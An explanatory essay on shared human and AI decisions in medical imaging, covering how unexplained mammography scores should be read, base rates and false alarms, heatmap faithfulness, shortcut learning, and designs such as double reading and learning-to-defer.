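# Shared human and machine decisions in high-stakes settings: unexplained imaging scores and accountability

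## What is a shared human and machine decision, and what does an imaging score tell the doctor?

In a hybrid decision system, a person and a machine-learning model both contribute to one decision under a set rule. Hospitals use such systems to read scans, some courts to judge whether a defendant is likely to reoffend, and some child protection agencies to choose which reports to investigate. Typically the model supplies a number and a person makes the final decision. In medical imaging, the clearest example, a radiologist may now read a scan alongside a score from a model that matches many specialists in accuracy, but the score usually comes without reasons. This raises the questions of whether doctors can make good use of such a score and who should answer for a joint decision that turns out badly.

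The practice is already common. In the United Kingdom, 75% of radiology departments use AI, up from 69% in 2024, and 58% use it to help find features of interest on scans (Royal College of Radiologists, *AI underused where it could deliver significant productivity gains, says RCR*, 2026). The US Food and Drug Administration has authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices (Congressional Research Service, *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, 2026), and Knowable Magazine puts radiology's share at about three quarters.

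*AI, Meet Human* (Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the computer science literature, describes a hybrid system by its task, its human and machine participants, the steps each takes and how those steps combine. In the simplest design, human oversight, the model makes a prediction and a person accepts or rejects it. Other designs send each case to either the model or the person, or let the two correct each other repeatedly before settling on an answer. Radiology mostly relies on oversight. The review *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026) treats the radiologist's authority to override the AI as indispensable, even where the software marks lesions or supplies risk scores.

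### A flagged mammogram

An invented case shows what oversight requires of a doctor. A 58-year-old woman with no symptoms attends routine breast screening. An AI gives her mammogram, an X-ray of the breasts, a score of 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the software flags her because the clinic's threshold is 0.6. The reader (the clinician who interprets the image) is an experienced radiologist who thinks the mammogram is normal. After seeing the flag, she looks again and still finds nothing suspicious, and the software doesn't explain the score.

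Under the clinic's rule, the reader decides. She can recall the woman for more imaging and perhaps a biopsy, which will cause some worry and most likely find no cancer. Or she can report the mammogram as normal, in which case most European programmes would next invite the woman for screening two or three years later.

Suppose that she reports it as normal and the woman turns out to have cancer a year later. People will ask who was responsible, and the word covers several things:

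- Responsibility, in the moral sense, is a matter of whether someone can fairly take the blame or credit for what happened.
- Accountability is the duty to answer for a decision to someone entitled to ask, and to bear the consequences.
- Liability is the legal duty to compensate for harm.

Accountability, liability and blame often fall on the same person, but they don't have to. A hospital can be liable for an employee's mistake even if its managers did nothing blameworthy. A radiologist can be accountable for a missed cancer, meaning she must explain her reading to a review panel, even if the panel then finds that she read the image well.

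### What the accuracy figures measure

The software is a classifier, a model that sorts cases into classes, here "cancer" and "no cancer". It gives each case a score and flags those above a threshold, which someone has to choose. The choice is always a compromise, because a lower threshold catches more cancers but also flags more healthy women. At a given threshold, sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whom the software flags, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom it clears.

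The AUC (area under the curve) measures how well the scores rank women, regardless of the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen woman with cancer has a higher score than a randomly chosen woman without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and an AUC of 1 is a perfect ranking.

Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested Google's mammography system on the records of 115,973 women from five British screening services. For cancers found at that round of screening, the system had a sensitivity of 91.3%, a specificity of 94.1% and an AUC of 0.978. Its sensitivity fell to 54.1% when the researchers also counted cancers found over the following 39 months. The first human reader's sensitivity on that count was 43.7%. Some of those later cancers were probably invisible or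 absent at the time of the scan.

A system can have a high AUC and still use a poorly chosen threshold. When Kelly and colleagues ran the system silently at 12 London sites, with no effect on patients' care, it ranked cases as well as before. But the threshold, which the team had chosen using older scans, was far too low. At one service the AI would have recalled 11.3% of women, against 3.8% for the first human reader, and at the other 12.3% against 5.3%. The team raised the threshold after about two weeks, and the AI's recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10%.

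A score is well calibrated if it matches how often the disease is present. Among women given a 10% probability of cancer, for example, about 10 in 100 should have it. A model can rank women almost perfectly and still be badly calibrated, because halving every score does not change the ranking. Kelly and colleagues found that their system was not perfectly calibrated to give a probability of disease. The 0.8 in the invented case therefore does not mean that the woman has an 80% chance of cancer, though a doctor might naturally read it that way.

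### Why most flags are false

Her actual chance is much lower. Suppose 60 of 10,000 women at a routine screening have cancer. This rate is realistic, since *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system* (Hovda, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) reports 5.9 screen-detected cancers per 1,000 examinations in Norway. An AI with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 94%, close to the figures for Google's system, would flag 54 of the 60 women with cancer. It would also flag 6% of the 9,940 women without cancer, or about 596.

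| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI flags | 54 | 596 | 650 |
| AI clears | 6 | 9,344 | 9,350 |
| Total | 60 | 9,940 | 10,000 |

Of the 650 flags, 596 are false, so the false discovery rate is about 92%. Of the 9,350 women whom the AI clears, 6 have cancer, so the false omission rate is about 0.06%. A doctor, or later a juror, can use these two rates to judge how far to believe a flag or an all-clear. Sensitivity and specificity instead measure how often the AI is right among women whose disease status is already known.

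Odds give the same result. Before the scan, the odds of cancer are 60 to 9,940, or about 1 to 166. A woman with cancer is 15 times as likely to be flagged as a woman without it (90% against 6%). Multiplying the odds by 15 gives about 1 to 11, or a probability of roughly 8%. A flag therefore raises a woman's risk about fourteenfold, but her risk before the scan was so small that she still very probably does not have cancer.

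The rarity of the disease causes this more than any weakness in the model. If half of the 10,000 women had cancer, the same AI would flag 4,500 women correctly and 300 wrongly, so only about 6% of its flags would be false. With 60 cancers in 10,000, specificity would have to reach about 99.5% before even half of the flags were right. Overall accuracy is also a poor guide, because a program that cleared everybody would classify 99.4% of women correctly without finding any cancers, compared with 94% for the AI in the example.

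Most of the women human readers want to recall also turn out not to have cancer. In the British records, counting cancers over the full 39 months, the first reader wanted to recall 55 of every 1,000 women screened, and 7.5 of those 55 had cancer, so about 14% of the recalls were correct. The AI flagged 65 per 1,000, of whom 9.3 had cancer, which is also about 14%. Screening programmes accept many false alarms because a missed cancer is much worse than an unnecessary appointment.

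A higher threshold makes each flag more likely to be correct but misses more cancers. The Norwegian data show this trade-off for a commercial system called Vara, counting both cancers found at screening and those diagnosed before the next round was due. Flagging the 10% of examinations with the highest scores catches 80% of the cancers, and about 6% of the flags are correct. Flagging only the top 1% raises the share of correct flags to about 39% but misses half of the cancers.

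*Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian, 2026) reports a survey of 65 radiologists who used an AI tool to look for bleeding in the brain on CT scans. Only 12 agreed that false alerts were infrequent enough to be acceptable. The paper describes an "accuracy paradox", in which a system with high measured accuracy feels inaccurate because the disease is rare where the system is used, so most of its alerts are wrong.

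### When the reader disagrees with the flag

The 8% is an average over all flagged women, including those whose cancers any competent radiologist would spot. In the invented case, a radiologist has looked at the woman's mammogram and found nothing. That should lower the estimate for her, though not to zero, because radiologists also miss cancers. In Norway, two radiologists read each mammogram independently. *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* (2022) found that for 23% of the screen-detected cancers, one of the two had scored the mammogram as negative.

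Some women like her do turn out to have cancer. Hovda and colleagues studied interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round. Of these, 344 had been among the 3% of examinations with the highest AI scores, and in 226 of them both radiologists had given the lowest possible score for suspicion. The British figures allow a rough estimate of the odds. The AI flagged about 6,700 women in whom that round of screening found no cancer, and around 280 of them (4%) were diagnosed with cancer within 39 months, compared with about 1% of all women without a screen-detected cancer. (The sample included extra interval cancers, added to match the services' known rates.) On the narrower count, which includes only cancers found at that round, all 280 of these flags are classed as false alarms.

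In the ScreenTrustCAD trial, an AI read mammograms alongside two radiologists, and doctors then discussed the flagged cases. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports that the doctors recalled only 4.6% of the women flagged by the AI alone, but 22% of those recalled had cancer. They recalled 14.2% of the women flagged by one radiologist alone, and 3.4% of those recalled had cancer. These figures don't show whether the doctors should have trusted the AI more, because they may have picked out the few AI flags with something visible to support them. In that case, cancer would be far less common among the remaining 95%. Only follow-up of the women who were not recalled can settle this.

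### Accurate but opaque

The reader cannot tell from these figures which kind of flag she is looking at. A model is opaque if its users cannot learn why it gave a particular output. It computes the score from a very large number of learned numerical weights, which do not correspond to the signs that radiologists look for. Such a model can still be accurate, because accuracy is measured by counting right and wrong answers over thousands of cases, which does not require knowing the reason for any single answer.

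A score is hard to interpret when the model rates a mammogram as suspicious but the doctor sees nothing wrong. If a colleague had flagged the image, the doctor could ask what the colleague had seen. The answer might be a faint cluster of calcium specks near the chest wall, and she could look there and judge for herself. With only a score, she has no specific finding to check. The model may have responded to a real sign of cancer too subtle for her to see, or to something harmless, such as a fold of skin. In both cases she has the same normal-looking image and the same 0.8, so looking harder may not help her tell which it is. Charles Kahn, the editor of the journal *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence*, described the problem to Knowable Magazine: "Is that really an abnormality, or am I missing something".

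Some flags have causes unrelated to disease. Kelly and colleagues found that their system recalled 10.9% of women imaged on a newer model of one manufacturer's X-ray machine, compared with 6.3% of those imaged on the older model, and they attributed the difference to a shift in the data. A reader at a clinic with the newer machine would see more flags but couldn't tell from any single flag whether the equipment had caused it.

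Many systems, including Google's, also mark a suspicious region on the image. The mark helps the reader by showing where to look, but it doesn't explain why the region is suspicious, and it can be wrong. Where Google's system had flagged women who later developed an interval cancer, its marks fell on the correct breast in 88% of cases and on the precise lesion in 58%. In a smaller review of 46 interval cancers, *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* (2026), another AI marked the right place in 16 cases and the wrong place in 11. When a system correctly flags a woman but marks the wrong spot, a reader who examines that spot and finds it healthy would have good grounds for dismissing a correct warning.

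In their formal account of oversight, Punzi and colleagues write the overseer's decision as a function that returns "accept" or "reject". Its general form has four inputs: the case, the model's prediction, the person's own expertise, and the model itself, meaning the rule by which it turns cases into predictions. They note that the person often has no access to the model or does not take it into account, which leaves only the first three inputs. The radiologist in the invented case has this difficulty. Beyond the mammogram, the score and her training, she can rely only on the model's average record, if anyone has told her what it is.

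Radiologists report giving little weight to scores that conflict with their own view. In the survey by Del Gaizo and colleagues, 33 of the 65 radiologists said they trusted the AI when it agreed with their interpretation, and 2 said they trusted it when it did not. The survey covered one tool in one company, and what doctors do with a score may differ from what they say about it. If the answers are accurate, these radiologists give the score the least weight when it could change their decision.

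The missing reasons also cause a practical problem. At the time of Kelly and colleagues' study, the National Health Service's breast screening software required an "assessment reason" for each recall, and the AI did not provide one. A reader who recalled a woman because of the score alone would have had no finding of their own to enter.

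## Why can't the model say why it gave that score?

The mammography system turns pixel values into a score through a very long series of multiplications and additions. It had no "assessment reason" to output because none of these steps produces one.

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes a typical image network that scores chest X-rays for pneumonia. Software first shrinks each X-ray to 224 by 224 pixels, so the network starts with about 50,000 brightness values. Its first layer applies a set of filters, which are small grids of weights. The network multiplies each weight in a filter by the brightness of the pixel beneath it and adds up the results. If the weights on the left are negative and those on the right are positive, the total is large where the image goes from dark to bright from left to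 right and close to zero where the brightness is even, so the filter detects vertical edges. The network moves the filter across the whole image to produce a feature map, a grid of numbers recording how strongly each place matched the filter.

The next layer applies its own filters to these maps instead of to the pixels, and the process continues through more than a hundred layers. The maps get coarser along the way, until the last ones are only 7 by 7 and each number in them depends on a large part of the X-ray. The network condenses these maps into 15 numbers and takes a weighted sum of those numbers, z. The function 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) then turns z into a score between 0 and 1. A sum of 0 gives a score of 0.5, and a sum of about 1.39 gives 0.8.

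The network has 6,963,081 weights, and nobody chose their values. Most began as the weights of a network for sorting everyday photographs. During training, the network scores an X-ray with a known label, and the software shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have brought the score closer to the right answer. It repeats this over many thousands of images. The shifts depend only on how close the final score is to the right answer, so training favours any filter that helps, whether it responds to fluid in the lungs, the edge of a rib or some mixture that has no name.

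A radiologist explains a reading by pointing to something in the image, such as a hazy patch at the base of the right lung, and connecting it to a disease. In the network, the same patch slightly changes many numbers, and each of those numbers also responds to other things. An engineer could print every multiplication behind a score of 0.8. The printout would be a complete account of how the score arose, but a reader could not compare it with the X-ray to check whether it made sense.

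### Complexity, secrecy and missing information

A score may be unexplained because the model is complex, because the vendor keeps its method secret, or because the reader never receives information that the vendor or hospital has.

These problems need different remedies. Zech and colleagues had full access to their own network and still had to run experiments to find out what it responded to, so publishing a complex model's weights does little to help a doctor understand its scores. Secrecy can make even a simple model opaque. If a company sold a formula that added up five risk factors but kept it secret, no customer could see how it worked, and disclosing it would solve the problem completely. Missing information is often the easiest problem to fix, since a hospital that knows how often its flags are false could show that figure on the screen.

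Opacity also depends on who is trying to understand the model. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes developers who cannot follow the computation, experts who cannot connect it to the science of their field, and lay users who cannot understand it in everyday terms. A radiologist may therefore find a model opaque even when its engineers understand it.

Bernstein, van Assen and colleagues (2025), in *Is a score enough?*, note that the method behind a score is often proprietary, but their main concern is that a score alone has no shared meaning. The mammography product MammoScreen gives scores from 1 to 10, while one from iCAD gives percentages, and a radiologist may see several scales in a day. After a product update, an image that used to score 3 might score 2, and the radiologist may not know that anything has changed. One radiologist might also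 think a biopsy is warranted from a score of 2 upwards and another only from 3, and either might change their mind with experience.

The comment relies largely on hypothetical examples and reports no new data. It proposes showing a false discovery rate and a false omission rate next to each score. Both would be calculated from the hospital's own past cases, using that score as the threshold. In its example, a score of 0.2 has a false discovery rate of 98%.

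That would help the reader in the invented case, but the false discovery rate at 0.8 describes everyone who scored 0.8 or more, including women who scored 0.99. If cancer is more common at higher scores, a woman who scored exactly 0.8 is less likely to have cancer than the rate suggests. The rates also don't show what prompted the score.

### How a heatmap is made

The most common attempt to fill this gap is a heatmap, a coloured overlay marking the parts of the image that most affected the score. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced one of the most widely used methods. Grad-CAM works on the network's last set of feature maps. Let Aₖ(i, j) be the number at position (i, j) in map k, and let y be the network's total for the disease in question, before the final function turns it into a score. The first step gives each map a weight:

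αₖ = (1/Z) Σ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

The sum runs over all Z positions in the map. The derivative ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j) measures how fast y would rise if that one number rose slightly, so αₖ is the average effect of map k on the total. The second step multiplies each map by its weight, adds the maps together and replaces any negative result with zero:

L(i, j) = max(0, Σₖ αₖAₖ(i, j))

Suppose there are only two maps, with weights of 2 and −1. Where the maps contain 3 and 1, the heat is 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5. Where they contain 0 and 4, the sum is −4, so the heatmap shows nothing there. Software then stretches the grid over the original image and colours it.

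A heatmap can show where the model found support for its score but not why, because the second formula adds all the maps together. The sum keeps each position but loses whatever distinguished one map from another, such as a response to edges or to texture. Selvaraju and colleagues acknowledge that their heatmap could locate the cat in a photograph but left unclear why the network had labelled it a "tiger cat". The heatmap also leaves out places that lowered the score, because the formula sets them to zero.

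Selvaraju and colleagues recovered some detail by multiplying the heatmap by a finer map from another method, Guided Backpropagation. The combined version, Guided Grad-CAM, showed features such as the cat's stripes.

### Do heatmaps reflect the model, and do they find the disease?

A heatmap is faithful if it reflects what drove the score. Nobody can judge this by eye, because heat on a tumour looks the same whether or not the tumour affected the score. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer, to erase what it had learned. A faithful heatmap should then change. Grad-CAM's heatmaps did, but those from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM stayed almost the same. They resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes without any training. Their convincing outlines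 therefore probably came from the photograph and showed the viewer little about the network.

A heatmap that passes this test depends on the model's weights, but it can still misrepresent them, and it can be a poor guide to the disease. In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020), Arun, Gaw and colleagues tried eight heatmap methods on chest X-rays, and each failed at least one of their four tests. XRAI located disease best, but its heatmaps changed too little when the researchers randomised the weights. Grad-CAM's heatmaps changed as they should, but they located collapsed lungs no better than a single fixed mask that the researchers made by averaging the positions in earlier cases.

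In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2021), Saporta, Gui and colleagues compared heatmaps with radiologists' markings for ten findings. Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven heatmap methods. It outlined two of the findings better than the radiologists did, but on average its overlap with the correct area was 27% worse than theirs, and 76% worse for lung lesions. The network recognised medical devices such as tubes with an AUC of 0.97, yet the heatmap's hottest point fell on the device only 36% of the time. Saporta and colleagues note that it is hard to know whether the model or the heatmap method causes such misses.

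Newer models have the same problem. In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) used a network that identified the type of brain tumour on MRI scans with 94% accuracy. The hottest point of its heatmap lay inside the tumour 27% of the time, and only 7% for tumours of the pituitary gland. Extra training aimed at making the heatmaps more consistent raised the overall figure to 36%, but three measures of faithfulness gave conflicting results on whether the heatmaps had become more faithful. A heatmap that points outside the tumour could well be faithful, because earlier research had shown that information there can predict the tumour type in this dataset.

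Heatmap accuracy varies widely between systems. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review for radiologists, cites a mammography study in which Grad-CAM's hottest point fell on the lesion in 41% of cases. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, the figure for 912 lung images was 91%. A hospital would therefore need results for its own system, but such results have been rare. The review reports that of 179 radiology studies from 2016 to 2021 that included explanations, only one formally measured their quality.

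Even a formal test of a heatmap can mislead. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) removed patches of breast MRI scans in order of their heat on the map and tracked how quickly the model's confidence fell. Grad-CAM did much better than a random order when they cut the patches out of the network's computation (0.34 against 0.51, where lower is better), but hardly better when they painted the patches black (0.347 against 0.355), probably because the altered scans looked unlike any in the network's training data. The network was only 57% accurate across three classes, so the ranking of methods may differ for stronger networks.

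### Right answers from the wrong evidence

The missing reasons matter most when a model has learned a shortcut, a clue that goes with the disease in the training data but is not a sign of it. Zech and colleagues combined X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34% showed pneumonia, with X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health, where 1.2% did. A separate network could tell where an X-ray came from more than 99.9% of the time. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. Ranking patients by hospital alone predicted pneumonia with an AUC of 0.861.

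Their pneumonia network reached an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the two sources together. Its AUC was 0.805 and 0.733 within each source, and 0.815 on X-rays from a third hospital system, in Indiana. To test whether the network was using the hospital to predict pneumonia, the researchers trained networks on 10,000 patients from each source and varied only how many had pneumonia. When the rate was 5% at both, the AUC was 0.739 on new cases from the same hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the other source, the network became better at recognising hospitals but worse at recognising pneumonia, so its AUC rose to 0.899 on new cases from the same hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana.

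Heatmaps helped to expose the metal token, which is a good reason for developers to use them, but they could not show the whole shortcut. On average, 36 of the 49 regions in an image were each enough to identify its source with at least 95% certainty, so removing the token would have left most of the problem in place.

*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) lists other known shortcuts, including surgical markings on photographs of skin and chest drains on X-rays. Doctors insert these drains to treat a collapsed lung. Zech and colleagues point out that a network that relied on the drains might miss patients who had not yet been treated, who most need a diagnosis.

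Some signals seem to have no location in the image. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race, which radiologists generally cannot do from a scan. The AUC was 0.91 to 0.99 for X-rays and 0.81 for mammograms. The researchers could not find a feature that explained these results. Body mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, and breast density with age had an AUC of 0.61. When they covered the regions heatmaps had highlighted, the networks' AUC fell but stayed at 0.67 or above, and one ninth of an X-ray was usually almost as informative as the whole.

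Later work has made this less alarming. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, published in December 2022, found that networks predicted race less accurately from heart ultrasound and seemed to rely on other characteristics that differed between the groups. *RadDiff* (2026) attributes race prediction from chest X-rays largely to non-biological factors, such as differences in how staff take the images. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) adds that a network's ability to detect race does not prove that a diagnostic model uses race. It cites research in which models for a single disease encoded race about as much as a network trained only on ordinary photographs.

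*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) tested 117 chest X-ray models on data from two hospitals. None showed a significant racial difference in AUC at either hospital. But with the same threshold for every patient, the false-positive rate (the share of patients without the condition whom the model flags) differed significantly by race in 107 models at one hospital and 54 at the other. No explanation of a single score would reveal this difference, so someone has to count the errors in each group to find it.

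### Models that people can follow

Since 2019, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued that high-stakes decisions should rely on models that people can understand directly, rather than on explanations added to opaque ones. In Afroogh and colleagues' version of the argument, a separate explanation that matched an opaque model perfectly would be an understandable copy of it, and nobody would need the original. An explanation of a model that remains opaque must therefore be wrong somewhere, or at least of unknown accuracy. This is a serious objection to relying on a heatmap for one patient, but a weaker one to using heatmaps to find faults during development, which Afroogh and colleagues accept as useful.

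One alternative is a prototype model, which compares regions of a new image with typical examples from its training and bases the score on the similarities. The reader can see that a region resembles a known cancer. But the network calculates the resemblance from its own feature maps, so it may treat two regions as alike for reasons the reader cannot see.

A concept model estimates signs that radiologists already use, such as whether a lump has spiky edges, and calculates the score from those estimates. A radiologist who thought the edges were smooth would know where she disagreed with the model. Researchers can also look for such signs in an existing network, using a method called TCAV. They supply example images with and without the sign, find the pattern in the network's internal numbers that separates the two sets, and measure how often shifting an image's internal numbers towards that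 pattern raises the score.

These restrictions may reduce accuracy, because a concept model can use only signs that somebody has named. In Norway, some of the interval cancers that AI scored highly had looked normal to both radiologists, and a model limited to recognised signs might miss more of them. The size of the loss in practice is disputed. The 2026 review for radiologists calls the supposed trade-off "increasingly contested" and says there is a strong argument for preferring an interpretable model if it performs as well as the opaque one.

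### Written reasons

Models that handle both images and text can now write a rationale alongside their answer, which is close to what the screening software's "assessment reason" field requires. But the rationale also comes from the same kind of opaque network. A model can write "irregular mass in the upper outer breast" because radiologists often use such phrases for suspicious scans. Even if this scan does show such a mass, the mass may not have affected the score.

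The review warns that these written explanations may be rationalisations, which describe a plausible route to the answer instead of the one the model took. It does not measure how often this happens. It recommends separately judging the explanations' clinical usefulness, factual accuracy, grounding in the image and faithfulness to the model's computation. Afroogh and colleagues are sceptical of explanations for opaque models in general, including large language models, and would rather have experts check the models' predictions against real outcomes.

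A written reason gives the person reading the scan something to check. If the reason mentions a mass and she finds it, she can report it as her own finding, regardless of what produced the score. The score could still be right if she doesn't find the mass, as it can be when the software marks the wrong spot.

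## In what ways can a decision be divided between people and a model?

In the invented case, the reader saw the AI's flag and then made the decision herself. With the same model, the clinic could instead have made her record her first opinion before showing her the flag, or used the score to choose which mammograms she read. Such choices affect how many cancers a service finds and whether anyone can later tell the reader's judgment from the model's output.

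| Design | What happens, in order | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| AI as adviser | The reader sees the scan and the AI output together | The reader |
| AI after an unaided reading | The reader records an opinion, then sees the AI output and may revise | The reader |
| AI as one of two readers | A person and the AI each give an opinion | Person and AI if they agree, otherwise an arbitrator |
| Triage by score | The AI scores every scan, and the score sets how many people read it | The assigned readers |
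| Deferral | A program sends some cases to a person and leaves the rest to the AI | A person on deferred cases, the AI on the rest |
| Independent judgments with a tiebreak | A person and the AI judge separately, and a second person judges if they disagree | Person and AI if they agree, otherwise the second person |
| AI alone for clear negatives | The AI clears the lowest-scoring scans, and people read the rest | The AI on cleared scans, people on the rest |

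### When people read every scan

When the AI advises the reader, the record contains her report and the score, if the hospital stores it. If she agreed with the score, nobody can tell whether she would have reached the same conclusion without it.

An unaided first reading solves this problem, as long as the software locks her opinion before it shows the score. A review panel can then compare her first opinion, the AI output and her final decision. In the invented case, the panel would see that she called the mammogram normal both before and after the flag. The first reading takes extra time because she has to enter an opinion twice.

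Many European screening programmes use double reading, in which two people interpret each mammogram, and an AI can replace one of them. The record then holds a human opinion, an AI opinion and, if they differ, an arbitrator's decision. The human opinion is independent only if the reader gave it before seeing the AI's. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a review of double-reading programmes, also describes a version in which both readers see the AI's marks as they read. Two readers who rely on the same marks may make the same mistake, which the record would show as agreement between two people.

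de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, kept the opinions apart in a study of 10,889 women in Aberdeen. Two people read each mammogram in the usual way and settled on a decision. The software then revealed the AI's opinion only if the AI had suggested a recall and the people had not. Human reviewers looked at those mammograms again and made the final decision, so the record shows which recalls began with the AI.

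The team also used the stored opinions to simulate other arrangements, bringing the total to 17. In one, the AI replaced the second reader whenever it agreed with the first. In a more cautious version, it did so only when both thought the woman did not need a recall, so a second person still checked every recall the first reader proposed. With the same AI and the same women, the reading workload ranged from 44% below that of ordinary double reading to 6% above it, depending on the arrangement. The simulations assume that people would read as they did in the study, but they may read differently once they know the AI is the second reader.

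In triage by score, the AI influences the decision without recommending an outcome. In the Swedish MASAI trial, as de Vries and colleagues describe it, the AI's risk score determined whether a mammogram got one reading or two. The record names the readers but contains no judgment that one reader was enough for a particular woman. Whoever chose the threshold made that judgment in advance for every woman whose score fell below it.

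### When nobody reads some scans

The AI can also clear the lowest-scoring scans by itself, which saves the most work where most scans are normal. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, a rapid review, reports that between 1% and 20% of chest X-rays show an abnormality. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, consider whether British hospitals can let AI report the normal ones without human review.

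In the earlier example of 10,000 women, the AI cleared 9,350, of whom 6 had cancer. If the AI worked alone, no one would read those 6 mammograms. A clinic could set a lower threshold for automatic clearance, which would leave fewer cancers unread but also save less work. The record of a cleared scan would show a score and a threshold. The only human judgments to examine would be those of the people who approved the system and chose the threshold.

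Pranav Rajpurkar and Eric Topol, who both study medical AI, want AI and radiologists to have separate roles. In one arrangement they propose, described in *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’* in Radiology Business, the AI handles some cases, radiologists handle others, and the two share the rest. They aim to avoid both automation bias (giving a machine's output more weight than it deserves) and automation neglect (giving it less). An experiment with radiologists, described later, found that most cases are best left entirely to either the AI or a radiologist.

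### How a model can learn when to defer

Dividing cases in this way requires a rule for choosing which ones go to a person. An early rule comes from research that Chow began in 1970 on programs that can decline to answer. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and a fixed amount c for declining, the program should answer only when its estimated probability of being right is at least 1 − c. If c is 0.1, it answers when that probability is at least 90%.

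This rule does not depend on who will handle the case next. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, proposed "learning to defer", which takes that person's strengths and weaknesses into account. In their example, a model is poor at detecting melanomas without pigment, so the older rule would pass such cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at them, patients may do better if the model keeps the case despite its uncertainty. Similarly, if the doctor's decisions are biased against some group, a less biased model should defer less often on patients from that group.

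Madras and colleagues replaced the fixed penalty for declining with the loss from the person's errors, plus an optional penalty for each deferral. They proved that their rule reduces to the older one when the person's loss is the same on every case.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, give the loss a general form. Let x be the scan, y the truth, h(x) the model's answer and m the person's answer. A second function, r(x), is 1 if the case goes to the person and 0 if the model keeps it. When every error costs 1, the loss is

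L(h, r) = E[ 1{h(x) ≠ y} · 1{r(x) = 0} + (1{m ≠ y} + c(x)) · 1{r(x) = 1} ]

E is the average over all cases, and 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in the braces is true and 0 otherwise. A case left to the model has a penalty of 1 if the model is wrong and 0 if it is right. A case sent to the person has a penalty of c(x) for the person's time, plus 1 if the person is wrong.

The best rule picks the cheaper option for each case, so it defers when

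P(m = y | x) − c(x) ≥ P(h(x) = y | x)

A case goes to the person if their chance of being right, minus a penalty for asking them, is at least as high as the model's chance. Suppose that on scans like this one the model is right 90% of the time and the person 93%. If there is no penalty for using the person's time, the case goes to the person. If the penalty is 0.05, it exceeds the 0.03 gain in accuracy, so the model decides the case.

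This version penalizes a missed cancer and a false alarm equally, which would be a poor fit for screening. With the general form of the loss, the designer can penalize a missed cancer more heavily.

Training a model to follow the rule is harder than stating it. Each error counts as 0 or 1, so a slight change to the network's weights usually leaves the total unchanged and gives training no direction. Mozannar and Sontag solved this by treating "defer" as one more class. A cancer classifier then has three outputs, for "cancer", "no cancer" and "defer", which add up to 1. For one training case the loss is

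−log p(y) − 1{m = y} · log p(defer)

The first term falls as the output for the correct answer rises. The second applies only if the person got the case right, and it falls as the output for "defer" rises. The average loss is lowest when each output is proportional to the chance that the corresponding choice is right, so choosing the largest output reproduces the optimal rule for the case where using the person's time carries no penalty. In the example above, the model's preferred answer would get 0.90/1.93, or about 0.47, and "defer" would get 0.93/1.93, or about 0.48.

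A simpler method is to train the classifier first and then compare its confidence with the person's record. Mozannar and Sontag show how this can fail when the model is too simple to learn everything. Suppose doctors always read one common kind of scan correctly. A model trained on all scans may fit both that kind and the others badly. If it learns to classify and to defer at the same time, it can defer to the doctors on the common kind and learn to classify the rest.

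These early results provide little evidence about real doctors, because Madras and colleagues used simulated decision-makers, and Mozannar and Sontag used simulated experts for their chest X-ray tests.

### CoDoC

Joint training requires changing the model, which a hospital usually can't do with a commercial product. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, most of them at Google and DeepMind, designed CoDoC, a system that works with a finished model. They described it in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (2022, final version 2023).

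CoDoC learns from the AI's score, the clinicians' opinion and whether the disease was present in each past case. It never needs the image. It estimates an "advantage function", which shows whether clinicians or the AI did better at each score. A setting between 0 and 1 controls how much sensitivity counts relative to specificity. The AI typically handles cases with very low or very high scores, while those in the middle go to a clinician (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023, *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*).

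Madras and colleagues had already described a version with two thresholds. The thresholds are hard to choose from a small number of cancers, because many pairs can fit the past cases equally well but perform differently on new ones. CoDoC's British training set contained only 243 cancers. CoDoC smooths its estimates across neighbouring scores so that the advantage function crosses zero at definite points, where deferral starts and stops.

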